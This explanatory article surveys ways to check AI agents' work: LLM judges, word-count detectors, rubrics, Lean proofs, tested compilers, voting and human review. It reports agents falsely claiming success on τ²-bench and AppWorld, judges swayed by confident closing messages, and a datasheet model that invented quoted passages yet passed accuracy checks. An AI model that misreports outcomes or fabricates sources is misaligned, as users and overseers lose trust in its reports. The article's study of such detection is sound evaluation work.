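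Most of the data came from τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks, where a program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. Models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent's last message claimed success. In 44%, the agent admitted that it was stuck, asked a question or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were unclear. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79% and tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

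The second benchmark was AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps through code and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8%. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded two agent designs that always record success.

Five models then judged a sample of the τ²-bench runs. Advani measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in every condition.

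| What the judge received | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.576 |
| The transcript and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 |
| The transcript, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| Only the user's requests and the tools' outputs | 0.605 |
| The transcript and the benchmark's own task specification | 0.632 |
| The transcript without the agent's last message | 0.640 |

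Sonnet did better without the agent's last message because judges treat confident wording as evidence. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three judges scored runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the true outcome.

Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but the test can't show whether judges work there. All 200 runs had failed, and the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer no every time and so get an AUROC of 0.5 for separating false successes from admitted failures. The lowest scores, such as Sonnet's 0.27 with a checklist, do suggest that judges rated false successes as more likely to be complete than admitted failures.

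A much simpler program detected false successes better than the judges did on τ²-bench. It learned from labelled runs which words and word pairs are associated with false success, and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on. When it flagged one run in ten, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

The last comparison is unfair to the judge. The published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the program sorted, but about 45% of the runs the judge sorted. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs in the second group would find only about 22% of the false successes there.

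The program's AUROC fell below 0.7 when it trained on airline tasks and then sorted shop tasks, or the reverse. It also needs runs with known outcomes to learn from, so someone has to check the environment first.

### Judges that can look things up

A judge with read access to the airline's database could search for the refund. The opening section's inequality, I(W; C) ≤ I(W; X), limits a critique C to the information about correctness W that the transcript X already holds. A query adds a new observation Y, which raises the limit to

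I(W; X, Y).

The agent's last message can't create a refund in the database, so the query result doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is.

The judge still has to look up the right thing. In BOBA-Bench, reviewers could run the code but still rarely told right from wrong. If an agent has switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, a judge that queries the line named in the agent's message will find roaming on and approve the work. The judge has to identify from the conversation which line the customer meant.

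Advani recommends direct checks of the environment where mistakes have serious consequences, but did not test a judge that makes them. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench suggest that such checks may help. In those tasks, the simulated customer can also check the phone's state, and false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and shop tasks. But telecom is only one domain, with just 15 false successes, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

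### Turning a vague task into criteria

Suppose an agent has to summarise a company's annual report for a bank that is considering a loan. "Is this a good summary?" gives a judge little to check. A rubric divides the question into parts:

| Criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It gives the total debt and the repayment dates | Compare with the accounts |
| Every figure matches the report | Search the report for each figure |
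| It mentions any doubts the auditor raised | Read the auditor's statement |
| It explains the main risk to repayment | Requires judgement |
| It omits nothing the bank needs | Requires knowledge of the bank and the company |

If criterion *i* has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the summary meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If all criteria have equal weight, a summary that gives the wrong total debt fails the first two but can still score 60%, even though it could badly mislead the bank. FrontierCode avoids this by giving a score of zero to any patch with a fault that would make maintainers refuse to merge it.

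A score of this form can also serve as a reward in training. Mehta and colleagues rewarded their coding model for the share of requested checks it passed and gave it zero if it broke protected behaviour. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Programs applied those checks. If a model applies them instead, training can also reward things that raise the score without improving the work, such as a confident closing message.

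Agreement rates between rubrics and experts need a baseline. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) wrote a rubric of four causes of failure for agents that extract values from technical documents, and a program applied it to the agents' logs. A person who hadn't seen the program's labels agreed with it on 24 of 27 runs, or 89%. But the person found nothing wrong in 21 of the runs, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 78% of the time. Using the rubric, the program caught only three of the six runs the person judged faulty.

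A crude rule can match human labels more often than a capable model given clear definitions. Advani labelled the τ²-bench failures by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and these labels matched a human reader's in 91.5% of 200 cases. GPT-5, using the written definitions, matched the reader in 83.5%.

Experts also disagree with one another, so even a good rubric couldn't match every expert. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had accepted.

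### Checking how the agent worked

Ye and Lin built their benchmark after a failure at the chipmaker Infineon, where they were choosing models for a service that reads datasheets (documents that list an electronic component's properties and limits). One model gave the right value for every test question, but it never opened a datasheet and invented the passages it quoted. A setting meant to produce well-formed answers had blocked the text that begins a tool call. The answers passed the accuracy check, and nobody noticed the problem until a person read the log.

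A right answer obtained this way is weak evidence that later ones will be right, because the model may not know the next component. Ye and Lin therefore wrote a detector that flags a run with a correct answer if the agent never navigated the datasheet, or if it navigated but never used the search or table tools that could confirm the value. The detector reads the harness's log, so the model can't invent entries in it as it invented quotations.

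To test the detector, the researchers planted 50 failures. They withheld the navigation tools in half the runs and the confirmation tools in the other half, and in all 50 they inserted an answer known to be correct. Scoring the answer alone flagged none of the runs and the detector flagged all 50, but the design guaranteed both results. The answers were already correct, and the detector's rules check for exactly the calls that the researchers had made impossible.

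The false-alarm result is more informative. The detector flagged none of 207 ordinary runs that gave correct answers. But those runs repeat the same 25 questions, so the result is still compatible with false alarms on up to about 11% of questions.

A log can show that an agent opened a document but not that it relied on the right one. In another 100 runs, Ye and Lin made the tools return either nothing or pages from a different component's datasheet. The agents gave eight answers, all wrong, and six of them accurately reported the contents of the wrong datasheet. The detector can't catch such runs, because the agent made all the expected calls.

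The datasheet can also be wrong. Ye and Lin compared its claims with physical measurements, but their equipment could test only 2 of 37, and only by confirming that a reading fell within the stated range.

### How Lean gives mathematics a compiler

A tired reader might miss the gap in a written proof that says a function is bounded because it is continuous. This reasoning works on a closed interval, but 1/x is continuous between 0 and 1 and grows without limit near 0.

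Lean is a language and program for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states a theorem and its proof formally, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. The theorem about continuous functions requires a closed interval, so Lean would report an error at that line and show the condition as unproved. An agent can then supply the missing argument or change its approach, and rerun the check. For mathematics, Lean therefore meets the conditions for a check that takes little effort.

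In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture implies that a wave can focus very intensely only for a short time. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, dates the AI-generated proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day.

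For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model also found the arguments first. People then prepared the manuscripts with its help, and afterward the model translated the arguments into Lean. Lean therefore serves mainly as a final check, though the model still has to fill any gap that the translation exposes.

Translation into Lean used to be too slow or unreliable for this. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Meta tried to translate 26 textbooks in May 2026 and produced a result full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, the same job took 30 hours.

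Lean checks the proof of a statement as written, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Suppose a translator accidentally limits a theorem about numbers to those both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so the theorem is true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it without a warning.

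A formal proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere in topology but not in smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six papers claim more, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

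### What the proofs leave out

Proofs about software have the same limits. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) tested Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote along with Lean proofs of its correctness. The proofs show that the compiled program behaves as the source program should, but they rely on a formal model of what each processor instruction does. They also don't cover the code that reads and writes text files.

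Rinard's system, ACDC, generated short random sequences of instructions, predicted their results using the processor model, then ran them on a real processor. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a fault. Repair agents traced the failures to five defects: three in the code that prints the instructions, one in the processor model, and one in both. The defect in both made the model put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order, so the proofs relied on a model that didn't match the real processor. Random sequences may use registers in ways that compiled programs don't, so the 82% is not the share of programs that Axon compiles wrongly.

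In another test, ACDC used Axon's printer to write out 13.8 million random programs, and Axon's parser could not read any of them because the two handled variable declarations differently.

Rinard uses the word *specification* only for the definition of what source programs mean. ACDC found no errors in that definition, but its tests didn't compare it with anything outside Axon. An error in the definition would be much like a mistranslated theorem, because the proofs would still hold, but for the wrong language.

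A proved checker can also reject correct work. Each of Axon's optimisations produces a certificate that it preserved the program's meaning, and the compiler discards the optimisation if the checker rejects the certificate. Testing with random programs led to 14 repairs, eight of them to the checker, which had been too strict. These false alarms could make the compiled program slower but not wrong. One of the other rejections caught a real bug, in which the optimiser overwrote a value the program still needed.

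The agents fixed every defect and rejection the tests found, and updated the proofs where necessary. Combining proofs and tests worked well here because the tests mainly checked the proofs' assumptions.

### Voting over a million small steps

An agent can also repeat the same work and compare the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses this approach, and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

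MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The model receives the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

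1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance.

| Wrong votes | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
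| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

MAKER used a lead of three votes and solved the whole puzzle without an error. The small steps were essential because two calls that each had to produce many moves would seldom agree on all of them. At a 1% error rate, the paper's cost formula implies that voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

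Voting works only if the model makes different errors on different attempts. Suppose that at one position the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. A single attempt would be right 40% of the time, but a vote that ends when one answer leads by three would be right only 23% of the time. More votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such position could ruin the run.

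Meyerson and colleagues checked for this before the full run. They had the model attempt 10,000 random steps twice, and it never got the same step wrong both times. But over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the system accepted long or badly formatted responses. MAKER therefore discards such responses, because the reasoning behind them has often gone wrong, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

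The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the strategy was in the prompt, the steps were obvious in advance, and each step had one correct answer that a program could match exactly. Two drafts of a report will rarely contain the same sentence, so another model would have to decide whether they agree.

### What human review costs and misses

People can supply knowledge that isn't in the transcript, such as what the customer really wanted. Their explanations can also be more accurate than a model's, as programmers' explanations of bugs were in Olausson and colleagues' experiment. But expert time is scarce. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours preparing each task.

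In mathematics, agents can produce results faster than reviewers can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error.

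Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. For these, a reviewer can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the original problem, although Leech and colleagues note that nobody had confirmed the match four days after the release. For the other results, someone has to follow the whole argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, about an earlier set of ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study the October 26 results.

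A verdict also doesn't help reviewers understand a result well enough to build on it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one AI-written paper explained routine preparation at length but buried the central idea, and that the Lean proof didn't help him understand the argument.

Careful human review also misses errors. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, into a form that a machine can check step by step. All the errors were minor and correctable.

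Where people can't read everything, an automated check can choose what they read. If 70 of 1,000 customer-service runs that look successful are false successes, a reviewer who picks 100 at random will include about seven of them. At the rates Advani measured, the 100 runs the word-counting program ranks as most suspicious would include about 50. The next 100 would add about 12, leaving about eight among the 800 that nobody reads. About half of the first 100 would be false alarms, so the reviewer would have to look up each refund in the database instead of relying on the transcript.
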